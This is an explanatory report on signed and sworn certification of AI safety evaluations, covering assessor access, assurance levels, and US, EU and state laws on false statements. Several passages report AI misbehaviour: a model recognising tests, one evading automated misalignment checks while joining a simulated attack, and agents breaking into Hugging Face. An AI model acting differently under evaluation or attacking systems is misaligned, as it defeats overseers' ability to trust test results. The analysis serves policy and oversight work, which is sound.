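# Sworn attestation and audit as safeguards for honest AI safety evaluations

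## From a model test to a signed certificate

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, things that might cause serious harm, such as writing working attack code or helping someone make a weapon. AI developers still run much of this testing themselves. Outside assessors increasingly run tests too, or check developers' claims, and governments have begun to write this outside scrutiny into law. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" (assessors that a government licenses or designates) and another creating a registry of evaluators. Illinois now requires large frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, to hire a third party every year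 to audit their compliance with its AI law.

Arrangements like these lead to someone signing a statement that others rely on. A regulator, customer or insurer usually cannot rerun the test. How much trust the signature deserves depends on what the signer could see and what happens to signers who slant the results. Mandated audits of frontier AI have barely begun, so much of the evidence on signed reports comes from older fields such as pollution control, nursing homes, tax returns and company accounts.

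Suppose a developer may release a model only if it succeeds in fewer than 20% of attempts at a dangerous task. An assessor runs 200 attempts and records 52 successes, or 26%, so the developer may not release the model. Many decisions, most of them out of public view, come between that count and the document a regulator receives.

### Choosing the test and running it

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk industries and splits every audit into three stages: setting the method, collecting the evidence, and judging it in a report. Different parties can handle different stages. In the cybersecurity of US nuclear plants, the operators' staff help collect the evidence and public bodies judge it. Frontier AI has no settled way of dividing the stages between parties.

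For frontier models, the developer mostly decides which danger to test for and where to set the threshold, the measured level at which a result triggers a duty. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards. Companies generally must have a policy, but they can largely choose what it contains. The definition of a dangerous capability therefore varies from company to company, and the threshold is often implicit. The 20% threshold in the example is unusually helpful to outsiders because it is explicit. However, developers and assessors typically don't publish a substantive threat model, an account of who might do what with the system, that would explain why the threshold is 20% rather than 5%.

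The developer also controls access. Most assessors have worked through an API, an interface for sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, under a confidential contract negotiated for that evaluation. Brundage and colleagues, describing practice up to the end of 2025, report testing periods that rarely exceeded a few weeks and often lasted only days. They also list more mundane obstacles, such as low limits on the number of queries, model updates halfway through a test, and providers switching to weaker versions without notice when load was heavy. So the assessor in the example may have stopped at 200 attempts because the testing period ended, and may not be sure which version answered.

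Access has deepened since then, though unevenly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases of assessors working inside a developer with something like an employee's access. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI later signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that offer model checkpoints, source code and training data as each evaluation requires. These arrangements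 remain voluntary, and outsiders learn their limits only if the parties publish them.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. The assessor picks the prompts, the tools and the number of tries, and may ask for a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual refusals. These choices can change the count a great deal. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper, which argued that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model that produces 52 successes for a patient questioner might produce far fewer for someone who asks only once. Published reports often omit the details a reader would need to tell which approach the assessor took.

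Scoring often requires judgment, though it looks mechanical. If the task is to write a working exploit, someone has to decide whether an exploit that works half the time counts as a success. The assessor judges this directly or uses grading software, and rubrics differ considerably between assessors. Readers see a score such as "52 of 200" but seldom the 148 transcripts marked as failures.

### From 26% to a public statement

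The 26% success rate comes from a sample of 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20% to 32%. If the model's true success rate were exactly 20%, 200 attempts would produce 52 or more successes only about 2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the excess. But an assessor who wanted to please the developer could point to the bottom of the interval and call the result borderline. The rule also doesn't specify whether "20%" means the measured rate or the underlying one. For this kind of problem, Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the assessor writes down the questions, metrics and success criteria before anyone knows the results.

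The developer normally reads the findings before the public does. It may have good reasons to ask for cuts, since a report on a dangerous capability can contain instructions for using it. The contract determines how much the developer can cut. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms allowed it to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement, though METR and Redwood did explain how much the redactions mattered. METR didn't need the approval of the four developers covered in its broader *Frontier Risk Report* to publish it, but the report omits some supporting context without marking where.

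Someone then signs the certificate. Who must sign, and who is responsible for a false statement, depends on the law in question. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work. The developer's staff often also give the assessor written representations that outsiders don't see, for instance about how they trained the model. An assessor can therefore honestly swear to a conclusion that relies on someone else's unsworn statements.

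Charnock and colleagues distinguish four grades of publication, which differ greatly in what they reveal about the 26%. With no disclosure, outsiders don't learn that a test took place. With a bare statement that it did, they learn the developer, the purpose and the dates, and may well mistake participation for a pass. A summary report would give the main finding, the level of access and the chief limitations. Only a detailed report would let a reader dispute the scoring. Some contracts could also include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings, leaving only the purpose and dates public. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly, with no right to remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

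Whoever uses the document makes the last decision. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, the developer's board and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report, and customers would receive a summary. A customer choosing between two models may have little more than the assessor's name and a one-sentence conclusion. Even an assessor with a serious finding may have no formal way to press the developer to act on it. METR's public report on its Anthropic pilot describes no escalation route if Anthropic declined to fix the vulnerabilities, although the company did act quickly on some of them.

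### What exactly somebody signs

The *test result* in the example is 52 successes in 200 attempts under stated conditions. An *audit opinion* is a judgement about whether a developer's claims or conduct meet a law, a standard or its own published rules. For example, an auditor might conclude that the developer followed its release procedure. A *certificate* is a signed document stating that a system or its developer meets a stated requirement. The requirement here is a rate below 20%, and the measured rate is 26%, so an honest assessor could not issue a certificate based on these results.

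A plain signature shows who endorses a document. The signed document is an attestation, a signed statement that something is true, if others can hold the signer accountable for it. A *sworn attestation* adds an oath or a declaration under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false statement can be a crime. Neither a signature nor an oath improves the evidence, and a reported 26% still comes from the same 200 attempts.

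Suppose the model gets a certificate anyway. The assessor may have lied, reporting 52 successes as 32 and certifying a rate of 16%. Or it may have run a second batch of 200 under a tighter time limit, counted 30 successes, and reported that batch accurately while leaving out the first. Every sentence in that report would be true, but the report would still mislead readers. Or a faulty grading script may have rejected correct answers, lowering the count to 35 without anyone noticing.

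These problems need different remedies. Penalties for false statements can deter the lie if somebody has a fair chance of finding the original logs. They are much less effective against the misleading truth, where it helps more to set the method beforehand and require the assessor to report every run. Penalties don't help with the faulty script, because the signer believes the result, so somebody else has to repeat the test. "Under-reporting" (reporting fewer or milder problems than the evidence shows) covers the lie and the selective report but not the honest mistake, and a reader who sees only the certificate cannot tell which of the three produced it.

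### How much the auditor can see

Signers can vouch only for what they had the means to check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make these limits explicit. Each level involves more time, more access and fewer things taken on trust than the one below. They say their cost estimates carry "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
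|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Standard methods brought out no dangerous capability; no glaring gap between policy and paperwork | The company's statements, largely at face value | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate (months at least) | Partial view of model internals; samples of logs; computing records; interviews across the company | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its release rule; the tested model is the deployed one | That the sampled areas are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
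| AAL-3, high (several years) | Full model internals and training data; any system, process or decision | No major undisclosed training runs; little room for concealment | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by independent teams | Even deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs, would come to light | That nobody has a wholly new evasion technique or an unknown break in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

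At AAL-1, the assessor in the example can sign a narrow statement that this version succeeded 52 times in 200 over three weeks of API access. It cannot determine whether the public will get the same version, or whether the company is already running a more capable related model internally. At AAL-2, the auditor can compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models, and can rerun some of the developer's own tests to catch cherry-picked results. According to Brundage and colleagues, audits at these two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch intentional deception. An oath at these levels therefore pushes the assessor to be honest but does little to test whether the developer is.

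The levels include less detail on how to protect the public from the auditor. AAL-2 adds stricter independence rules, such as cooling-off periods between jobs, but an oversight body does not read the unredacted report or have the power to inspect the audit itself until AAL-3. AAL-4 relies partly on "hardware attestation", in which a chip generates a cryptographic statement about which software it ran and no person swears to anything.

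In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They suggested AAL-3 would be possible in early 2027 at the earliest and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest, both only with heavy investment. METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI don't fit neatly into one level. The assessors had some of the inside access that the higher levels require, but only for days or weeks, with few people and on a narrow question, so the breadth of their work looks more like AAL-1.

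### Why company accounts are easier to certify

Financial auditing is the natural model, and much of it carries over. A company prepares a financial statement, an outsider examines the confidential records behind it, and auditors have long experience in telling error from fraud. Brundage and colleagues treat the system card, a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks, as the counterpart of the financial statement.

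Accountants, however, work to common standards, while frontier AI has no generally accepted audit criteria. Two competent assessors could measure 26% and 12% on the same model without either breaking a professional rule. The methods are also unlikely to settle soon if Krywko is right, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the systems are evolving faster than the means of evaluating them.

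Annual accounts also cover a year that is already over, whereas a developer can keep changing a model after the test. It may rewrite the standing instructions, relax a filter or connect a new tool without retraining the model, and each change can alter what users can get from the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it covers, and lapse when any of these changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

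I think the worst difficulty lies in the logic of a negative finding, rather than in access or timing.

Fifty-two successes show that the model can do the task. If the assessor had recorded 20, that would show only what this assessor got out of the model with these prompts in this much time. The worst behaviour a test finds is a lower bound on the worst the model can do, but the release rule requires an upper bound, a rate below 20%.

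An auditor looking for hidden debts has a similar problem, but a model, unlike a ledger, may behave differently while it is being examined. Charnock and colleagues cite a training run of OpenAI's o3 model in which signs in its written reasoning that it recognised a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily hold back, but its results become weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. In their more direct example, Anthropic's automated evaluations detected no severe misalignment in an experimental model known as "Hacker-Opus", which nonetheless showed a strong propensity to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who signed a truthful report of those evaluations would still have been wrong about the model.

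## What AI laws require to be signed, and who answers for a false statement

Most AI safety laws hold the developer responsible for a false statement and place almost no responsibility on the assessor. Requirements for sworn statements are even rarer than rules that hold assessors responsible. California's privacy regulations require a company executive to make a declaration under penalty of perjury, but the auditor gives only an ordinary signature, and the declaration concerns data protection rather than dangerous capabilities. The other regimes below require at most an ordinary signature on statements about the safety of a frontier model.

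| Regime | Who signs | What they certify | Oath? | Who gets the unredacted report | Cost of a falsehood to the developer | Cost to the assessor | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No outside signer | Nothing; the developer publishes its own reports | No | No audit report exists | Up to $1 million per violation; good-faith exception | None | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside signer | Nothing; the developer publishes its own reports | No | No audit report exists | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | None | 1 January 2027 |
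| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditor reports yearly | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks | No | The developer keeps it; no express state right to see it | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats; good-faith exception | No specific penalty | Law 1 January 2027; audits 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered assessors and IVOs, if a developer hires one | Results against standards still to come | No | Not settled | No audit duty to breach | Possible loss of status | SB 813: 1 January 2027 |
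| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Lead auditor | "The results of the audit" | No, signature | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up to $1 million per violation per day | No specific penalty | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | IVO's lead official | Accuracy, completeness, qualification, no conflicts, compliance with the rules | No, signature | Under Secretary; Attorney General on request | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Loss of licence; no fine | One year after the first suitable IVO gets a licence |
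| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No required outside signer | Nothing; the developer reports to the AI Office | No | AI Office, for developers that signed the Code of Practice | Up to €15 million or 3% of world turnover | No specific penalty | Fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer; a "notified body" for some systems | Conformity with the Act | No, signature | Notified body and authorities | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading replies | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 and August 2028 |
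| White House accord | Company heads | Nothing about any model; they promise controls and an auditor | No | No enforceable right | None | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Company executive; auditor separately | That the company completed its audit or risk assessment | **Yes**, for the executive only | State agency, on request for risk assessments | Perjury by the executive: two to four years | No specific penalty | First filings 1 April 2028 |

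### What the states ask for

California's SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the developer to sign. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. The report must state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but the developer writes that statement and the evaluators don't have to endorse it.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its own framework. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty. The law excuses a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If the faulty grading script in the earlier example had cut the count from 52 to 35 and the developer honestly published 35, it would have acted in good faith. But its statement might still not count as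 reasonable if nobody had checked the script.

According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), New York's RAISE Act and the California and Illinois laws are very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires an audit. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's maximum stays at $1 million.

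Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The auditor must describe whether the developer complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail. DLA Piper points out that the law doesn't define internal controls. An accountant can look the term up in a professional standard, but an AI auditor will have to decide what it covers before giving an opinion.

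Under the Illinois law, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework, and only indirectly whether the framework's rules were any good. If the framework forbids release at 20% and the developer releases a model that measured 26%, the auditor should report a breach. If the limit had been 30%, the developer could have released the same model with a clean audit.

The developer may redact the audit report before the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive it, removing what it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns permit. DLA Piper found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version, although the developer must keep one for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five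 years afterwards. The attorney general could presumably demand that version after opening an investigation, but would start with the redacted copy when deciding whether to open one.

DLA Piper's account also doesn't mention an oath or a separate penalty for an auditor who reports falsely. Ordinary contract and fraud law would still apply. A developer could sue over a careless audit if it had paid for a careful one, but it would have no reason to sue if it had wanted a flattering report and got one.

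California's two newer laws provide for AI assessors but don't require anyone to use them. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. The law sets up independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must meet requirements on expertise, methods and independence, and convenes working groups to identify safety standards. AB 1405 creates the registry of assessors.

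An earlier draft of SB 813 was more specific about dishonest assessors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, describes a new commission that would have written procedures for suspending or removing auditors on grounds including material misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor documentation. The same draft ruled out liability based solely on failure to meet one of the commission's standards. The senator's announcement of the signed law mentions neither the commission nor those grounds, so the June list can't be assumed to be current law. A registry does give California a registration to withdraw from an assessor who lies, but losing it is a mild penalty when developers can do without a registered assessor.

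Other states are still deciding. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has told its officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah lawmakers are considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to handle companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, told the same panel that legislators first need to define what an AI audit would measure. He represents companies that would have to pay for the audits, but his objection is fair, because a signer can hardly be held to a false statement of compliance if nobody has settled what compliance means.

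### The two signatures in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed signing rules are in the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require two outside reviews with different signers.

The first is a yearly compliance audit. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, if they had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, "certifying the results of the audit". The bill doesn't explain what that phrase commits the auditor to. It might mean that the results are correct, or only that the auditor reached them.

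The second review applies to the very largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must hire a licensed IVO to assess whether their safety arrangements are adequate, including for models they use only internally. The IVO reports at least every six months, and here the signature has definite content. The lead assessment partner, or an equivalent official, certifies that:

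- the report is accurate and omits no material information;
- the IVO was qualified to do the work;
- the IVO is free from conflicts of interest, as the regulations will define them;
- the assessment followed the regulations.

The words about omission would make the certificate false if the assessor reported only the second, more flattering batch of attempts, because the missing batch is plainly material. Every number in the report would still be correct, so a certificate that covered only accuracy would be true.

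The same signature is a much weaker safeguard for the main conclusion. The IVO must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A prosecutor could use the logs to check whether an assessor recorded 52 successes or 32, but would have great trouble showing that an assessor didn't believe their own judgement that a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of mass death.

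The bill has some good rules about timing. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a finished report before the regulator sees it, though the bill doesn't address drafts. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the findings, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary receives the developer's response and the IVO's opinion within 30 days of the original report. If the IVO later concludes that new information undermines a favourable finding, it must file a supplementary report within seven days.

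Access to the unredacted text also differs between the two reviews. The Under Secretary gets the IVO's full report directly, and both the Under Secretary and the Attorney General can demand the full text and its supporting materials. For the compliance audit, one clause gives both officials only a redacted report, but another requires a developer that redacts a published document to send the Under Secretary the unredacted copy. Together, these clauses seem to give the full audit report to the Under Secretary but not to the Attorney General. The reason for this isn't obvious, since the Attorney General would bring the case.

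### Who pays under the FRONTIER Act

Section 5 of the bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in any report or opinion. But the section's civil penalties apply to "a very large frontier developer" that breaks certain listed subsections, and the ban on IVO misrepresentation isn't one of them. An IVO that knowingly reported 52 successes as 32 would violate Section 5 but face no civil penalty under it.

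This may be partly an accident of drafting. The list of punishable violations includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports but imposes no duty on developers. It leaves out the subsection requiring developers to hand over unredacted reports. Somebody may well have renumbered the bill without updating the list. But adding the missing subsection would still not expose IVOs to penalties, because the penalty clause covers only developers.

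An IVO can still lose its licence. The regulations must require the Under Secretary to revoke it upon finding that the IVO failed to meet its obligations under section 5, which include the ban on misrepresentation. They must also require revocation if models the IVO verified fail to reach acceptable levels of mitigation, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Under this second rule, an assessor who believed the faulty grading script could lose its licence for an honest mistake. An assessor who falsified the count might face no heavier sanction under the bill. Assessors would have good reason to be careful, and also to protect themselves by recommending every fix they could think of.

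Victims would have little recourse against the IVO. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims for loss connected with a catastrophic risk that comes to pass in a model they assessed. The sole exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", a term defined as in the federal law that shields vaccine makers and others during health emergencies. The plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. The plaintiff also cannot get the IVO's internal documents until the IVO has had a reasonable chance to ask for dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request.

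A hospital group that lost $2 billion of property in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied, because the exception covers only bodily harm. The bill thus goes well beyond protecting honest error. There is a case for that narrower protection, because few firms would assess frontier models if a single missed danger could bankrupt them, and insurers would find the risk hard to price.

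The immunity is limited. It covers only losses from catastrophic risks that materialise, so an investor or customer who relied on a false report and lost money without any catastrophe could still try an ordinary lawsuit. It applies only to licensed IVOs, so the compliance auditor in the first review has no immunity from suit, and also has no licence to lose. Because the immunity concerns claims for loss, it would not appear to block a prosecution. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code already makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter before a federal agency, even without an oath. An IVO official who sent the Under Secretary a falsified count could be prosecuted under that law, regardless of what the FRONTIER Act left out.

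Under the bill, a developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in the public report that accompanies a model. The bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, though a knowing falsehood seems unlikely to qualify. For the very largest developers, a material misrepresentation or omission in the response to an IVO's report carries the same maximum penalty of $1 million, and that provision doesn't mention knowledge. In both cases each further day counts as a new violation, so a false response that stood for 30 days could cost up to $30 million if a court treated it as continuing. False information in a developer's registration statement costs $10,000 a day.

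A developer must give the IVO access to records, staff and systems, and faces penalties if it refuses, but the bill has no express ban on lying to the IVO. Suppose an employee falsely tells the assessor that the model under test is the one the public will get, and the IVO certifies a report that repeats the claim. The IVO has not broken the ban on misrepresentation, because it didn't know the claim was false. The developer gave access, and the false statement appears in the IVO's document rather than the developer's. A government lawyer could argue that false answers amount to a denial of access, or that the developer's later response repeated the lie, but a direct ban on misleading an assessor would be simpler.

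The only criminal penalty the bill itself creates is up to ten years in prison for willfully violating an order to suspend or restrict a model, and it does not cover reports. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order if a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and an IVO that finds such a risk must refer it within 72 hours. A July summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) gives the civil penalty for violating an order as up to $10 million per violation per day.

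Much of this may change before any vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the sponsors' bill, H.R. 9925, was under revision. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party audits, which would threaten the Illinois requirement before the first audit took place. Under the terms in a summary that Trahan released on 19 November, more protective state laws would survive. She promised the full text later, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days afterwards that it had not appeared.

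Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. The new version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Neither roundup mentions the hearing that supporters had hoped for in November. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Two of the three speakers on Keith's panel, one from Utah's legislature and one from a privacy group, doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year.

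### Europe fines the misleading answer

The EU AI Act has much larger fines than American laws and covers misleading an assessor in more detail, but the legal position of those who assess frontier models is no clearer than in America. The Act separates general-purpose models, which include frontier models, from "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

The European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access to a model or for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. A developer that reported an incorrect count of 35 successes because it never checked the grading script could therefore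 be liable for negligence, although an American rule against knowing falsehoods would not apply.

The Act leaves most of the detail on outside testing to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. The developer submits a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, without redactions unless national security law requires them, and attaches any outside evaluators' reports that confidentiality permits. The evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. The Code does not require them to swear to anything.

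For a high-risk system, the developer signs a declaration that the system conforms with the Act, which includes the signer's name and function, and takes responsibility for that conformity. The developer assesses most of these systems itself, but for some, a notified body (an assessor approved by a national authority) examines the system and issues a certificate valid for up to four or five years.

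Here, a company that gives a notified body misleading information in reply to a request faces a fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, a rule the FRONTIER Act lacks. A notified body that breaks its own duties, including those on independence and competence, can face fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. It must also carry liability insurance unless the state assumes its liability. However, a frontier developer's outside evaluators are not notified bodies, so neither rule covers a capability test like the one in the example. The high-risk duties have also been postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

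### A signed promise and a sworn filing

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. By signing, they made promises about future conduct but certified nothing about any model. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Consumer regulators might bring an ordinary deception case against a company that later falsely claimed to have an outside auditor, but the case would not be for breach of the accord.

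The oath appears in much less prominent rules, the regulations of the California Privacy Protection Agency. Since January 2026, these have required many businesses that handle Californians' personal information to carry out cybersecurity audits, risk assessments or both. The risk assessments cover some AI uses, such as automated decisions about jobs or loans and the training of systems that make them.

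Each business subject to the audit rule must certify to the agency that it completed its audit. A member of its executive management files the certification and declares, under penalty of perjury, that the information is true and correct and that the business has not tried to influence the auditor's decisions. The first certifications are due on 1 April 2028 for businesses with over $100 million in annual revenue, in 2029 for those with between $50 million and $100 million, and in 2030 for the rest. The filing on risk assessments carries a similar declaration under penalty of perjury. The first such filing is also due on 1 April 2028 and covers assessments from 2026 and 2027. California punishes perjury with two, three or four years' imprisonment.

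The auditor's statement is part of the audit report and needs only a signature. The highest-ranking auditor certifies that they made an independent review, used impartial judgement and "did not rely primarily on assertions or attestations by the business's management". Many frontier AI assessors could not honestly certify that last point today. An auditor at AAL-1, the lowest level in the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, relies heavily on such statements from management.

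The executive's oath also covers only the contents of a short filing, chiefly the statement that the audit or assessment took place, and not the findings. The agency doesn't automatically receive the underlying reports, though a business must produce its risk assessments within 30 days if the agency or the attorney general asks. An executive could therefore file on time and truthfully declare under penalty of perjury that the company had completed its audit, even if the auditor had found serious failures in every system.

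## What an oath or a personal signature adds

Under US federal law, lying to a federal agency is a crime with or without an oath, and the maximum sentence is usually five years either way. The effect of an oath or a signature on the signer's behaviour is harder to establish. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on this, but mostly with small sums of money at stake, and the few studies of real auditors have conflicting results.

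### Perjury and plain false statements

The perjury statute, as printed in GovInfo's *§ 1621. Perjury generally*, covers sworn testimony and also a sworn written "declaration, deposition, or certificate". To convict an assessor over a certificate, a prosecutor has to prove that:

- the assessor took an oath that federal law authorises, or signed a declaration with the same legal force;
- the certificate contained a false statement;
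- the statement was material, meaning roughly that it could influence the decision at hand;
- the assessor did not believe the statement and made it willfully.

The last requirement excludes honest mistakes. The Congressional Research Service's *Perjury Under Federal Law* (2010) quotes the usual judicial formula, which requires a "willful intent to provide false testimony" rather than confusion or a faulty memory. An assessor who counted 52 successes and swore to 32 would meet all four conditions, but one who swore to 35 because of the faulty grading script would not, no matter how carelessly they had checked.

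The signer doesn't need a notary. Under *28 U.S. Code § 1746*, wherever federal law requires or permits a sworn written statement, an unsworn one generally has the same force if the signer dates it and declares it true under penalty of perjury. FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 1746* gives the one-sentence wording, and US tax returns carry a similar declaration. The Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, notes that such a declaration, if false, can be perjury even if no law required an oath, but that the case law is "extremely limited".

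The phrase "under penalty of perjury" probably has much less legal effect in a private document. Suppose an assessor writes it on a report for a hospital that is choosing an AI model, and no federal rule requires or permits sworn evidence on the matter. The assessor has probably not risked a federal perjury charge, and the hospital would have to rely on fraud or contract law.

The federal false-statement law, *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, doesn't require an oath. Besides false statements, it covers using a false document and hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". Outside terrorism cases, its maximum sentence is the same as that for perjury, as given in FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1621*. *18 USC Sec. 1001*, a page from TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, reports 190 convictions under the law in fiscal year 2026, apparently up to March.

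If the FRONTIER Act required an IVO's official to swear to the report, the possible sentence for a falsified count would stay the same. But the oath would make it harder for the official to claim later that they hadn't taken the statement seriously, which would help a prosecutor prove willfulness. An oath might add more in Illinois, where the audit report goes to state officials and the federal false-statement law would not normally apply.

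### True answers that mislead

The film producer Samuel Bronston was testifying under oath about his company's bankruptcy when a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he didn't mention that he had also had a large personal account in Switzerland for over five years. The government prosecuted him for perjury and won in the lower courts.

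In 1973 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the perjury statute does not cover a literally true answer, even if the witness means to mislead. He said it was the lawyer's job to notice that Bronston had dodged the question and to ask it again.

The assessor who ran two batches of 200 attempts could swear that the model succeeded 30 times in 200 under the stated conditions, and under *Bronston* that would not be perjury. No one cross-examines the signer of a certificate, so whoever drafts it has to anticipate the questions a cross-examiner would ask. If the signer must swear that the report lists every attempt on any version of the model between two dates, including abandoned runs, leaving out the first batch makes the certificate false. The FRONTIER Act's certificate that a report omits no material information covers some such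 omissions, but the signer can still argue about what was material.

The false-statement law's concealment clause might cover some omissions that perjury law does not. However, federal courts have generally required proof that a statute, regulation or government form obliged the person to disclose the missing fact, so much still depends on the questions on the form.

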